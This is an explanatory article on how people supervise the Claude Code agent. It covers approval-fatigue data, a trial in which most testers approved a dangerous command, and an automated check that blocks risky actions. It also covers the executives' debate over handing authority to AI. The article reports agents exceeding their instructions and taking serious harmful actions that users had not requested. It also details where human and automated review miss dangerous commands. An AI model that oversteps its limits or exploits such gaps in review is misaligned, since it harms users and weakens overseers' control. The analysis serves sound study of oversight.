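Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They might trust the agent, but they might also click "yes" out of habit or because they are tired of being asked.

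The approval rate alone does not show which of these explanations is right, because most commands are harmless. Suppose an agent asks permission 1,000 times and one of the commands is dangerous. Someone who reads every request and makes no mistakes approves 999, only one fewer than someone who approves everything without reading.

Anthropic had a research firm run a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. During a coding task, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which did not run if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

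Fatigue can explain why the share of testers who caught the command fell from 17 to 5 per cent, but not why 83 per cent missed it when they had seen few requests. Habit better explains most of the misses. Programmers click through permission requests in many kinds of software, so they may already have the habit when they start. Some testers may also have read the command without recognising the danger, but the approval rate doesn't distinguish them from testers who didn't read it.

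The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose, so the test probably makes reviewers look more careless than they are at work. But real users reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent submits before starting a task. A plan is easier to read than a computer command, and it prompts users to consider what they want. Users who reject that many plans do not seem to trust the agent's judgement in general, so trust is a poor explanation for their approving almost every command.

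A decision to stop the requests altogether is better evidence of trust, because the user has to choose it. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20 per cent of sessions. The share rose to over 40 per cent among people who had used it about 750 times. Experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for people who had used it about 10 times. ("Turn" here means one stretch of work between a user's messages.)

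Both trends could result from a change in how people supervise. Someone who has to approve every action can stop a mistake by refusing, while someone who has turned approvals off has to watch the work and interrupt. Experienced users may therefore interrupt more often because they approve fewer actions, and not necessarily because they are more worried. But the figures do not show whether they interrupt at the right moments. The figures also do not follow a fixed group of people, and users who disliked the agent probably stopped using it long before their 750th session.

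Anthropic says the rise may partly reflect people adjusting the settings to their preferences, not only growing trust. Convenience is an obvious motive, since someone who trusts an agent moderately may still prefer an occasional mistake to hundreds of interruptions. By mid-2026, a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions started with all permission requests turned off.

Anthropic's internal figures are closer to what calibrated trust would produce. Between August and December 2025, its staff went from 5.4 interventions per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because they trusted the agent more as it improved, but a more capable agent would also need fewer corrections even if their trust had not changed. Anthropic's employees also know far more about the agent than most users do.

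Anthropic, which sells AI agents and so has an interest in users checking them less, argues that people still give its agents less freedom than the agents could handle. The typical turn lasts about 45 seconds, whereas the evaluation group METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model since superseded, could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. The Decoder points out that this estimate is for a 50 per cent chance of success. Users have good reason to keep checking an agent that fails half the time on long jobs.

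### When a second program gives the approval

In August 2026, Anthropic made a new "auto mode" the default for many Claude Code users, in place of permission requests. In this mode, an automated check reviews each action before it runs and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then looks for another way or asks the user. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the tool goes back to asking for permission. Developers disclosed several cases in 2026 in which agents had exceeded their instructions, so the check has to catch the agent's mistakes as well as attacks from outside.

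The check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands from the trial with paid testers. Anthropic's figures allow a comparison of the two on the same commands.

| | Tester rejected the command | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The check alone would have stopped 937 commands. Requiring approval from both the check and the tester would have stopped 943, only six more, so the human tester added almost nothing to the check in this trial. A reviewer who was looking for danger and had something to lose might add more, and Anthropic still recommends that people personally review risky changes to systems that customers depend on.

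Evidence from real sessions supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different tasks. Anthropic was also arguing for its own product, and a model graded the harm.

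Accidents could increase overall even if an automated check judges each command better than a person does. The testers let through 86 per cent of the dangerous commands, and the check let through 11 per cent. If agents in auto mode ran more than eight times as many commands, with the same share of dangerous ones, more dangerous commands would get through in total. Anthropic advertises longer unattended work as one of the benefits of auto mode.

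The new default also requires users to trust the check, because they no longer judge the agent's commands one at a time and get no warning when the check misses a dangerous one. Most people keep a product's default settings, so a rise in unattended use after August 2026 would be much weaker evidence of trust than the earlier figures.

### Completing a task and governing a society

In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about how much authority people should hand to AI. On 25 November, the news site Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to AI systems that are far more intelligent than people. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) describes the argument that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing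 to let it do so becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters of this argument say that if statistics show driverless cars are safer, people should drive much less or stop altogether.

Mills connects this view with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

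Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. He said the report had confused AI governing society, which he opposes, with AI completing a particular task from start to finish, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. Axios stood by its report, according to Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

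Amodei supports automating tasks and opposes AI government for different kinds of reasons. His case for automation is mostly about results, since it can save lives and create wealth, though he calls his view mixed. In the full post, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reprints, he accepts that society may want to slow some automation to protect jobs, and that people may prefer to do some things themselves even if AI does them better. He opposes AI government regardless of its results, comparing it to autocracy and saying that people should not give up self-determination even if an autocrat made better decisions, which he doubts.

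Driving offers clear examples of the difference between delegating a task and governing people. A passenger who orders a driverless taxi delegates a task, and can order a different taxi next time. A law that banned people from driving because software was safer would be an act of government. The same crash statistics could support both choices, but in Amodei's view only a democratic process could justify the ban. Mills reports an argument that moves from the first choice to the second by concluding that people should stop driving because the software is safer.

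Other cases, such as software that scores every loan applicant in a country, fall in between. The software performs one narrow task millions of times, and the combined result works much like a policy on who may borrow, though nobody would have voted on it or handed over any power of government. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that people will end up depending on financial and political systems they no longer understand. Automating tasks alone could cause this, so opposing AI government is not enough to prevent it.

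Some critics doubt that Amodei's denial is sincere. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that support for a handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. The remark about life-critical cases fits Amodei's distinction if he meant tasks such as driving or surgery. An idea in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is harder to reconcile with that distinction. In it, AI systems distribute economic resources according to what they judge worth rewarding in people, and deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. But he raised the idea as one possible future economy, suggested that the judgements could derive from human values, and did not recommend it.

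The executives disagree less about their products than about how to describe them. Altman called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea", and Amodei used the same phrase about turning over governance. Their companies all sell models that do more and more work without supervision, as Amodei pointed out when he accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control. He has a commercial interest in saying that Anthropic is no different from these rivals, who have a commercial interest in suggesting otherwise.

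Amodei's most specific limit is that Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build its own successors without "meaningful human supervision or understanding". Claude already wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. The limit therefore depends on what the company's engineers do with code they did not write. If they approved commands one at a time, as the paid testers did, they would probably miss most of the dangerous ones. They are more likely to notice a bad plan, but an agent can still run a dangerous command while carrying out a plan they have read and approved.
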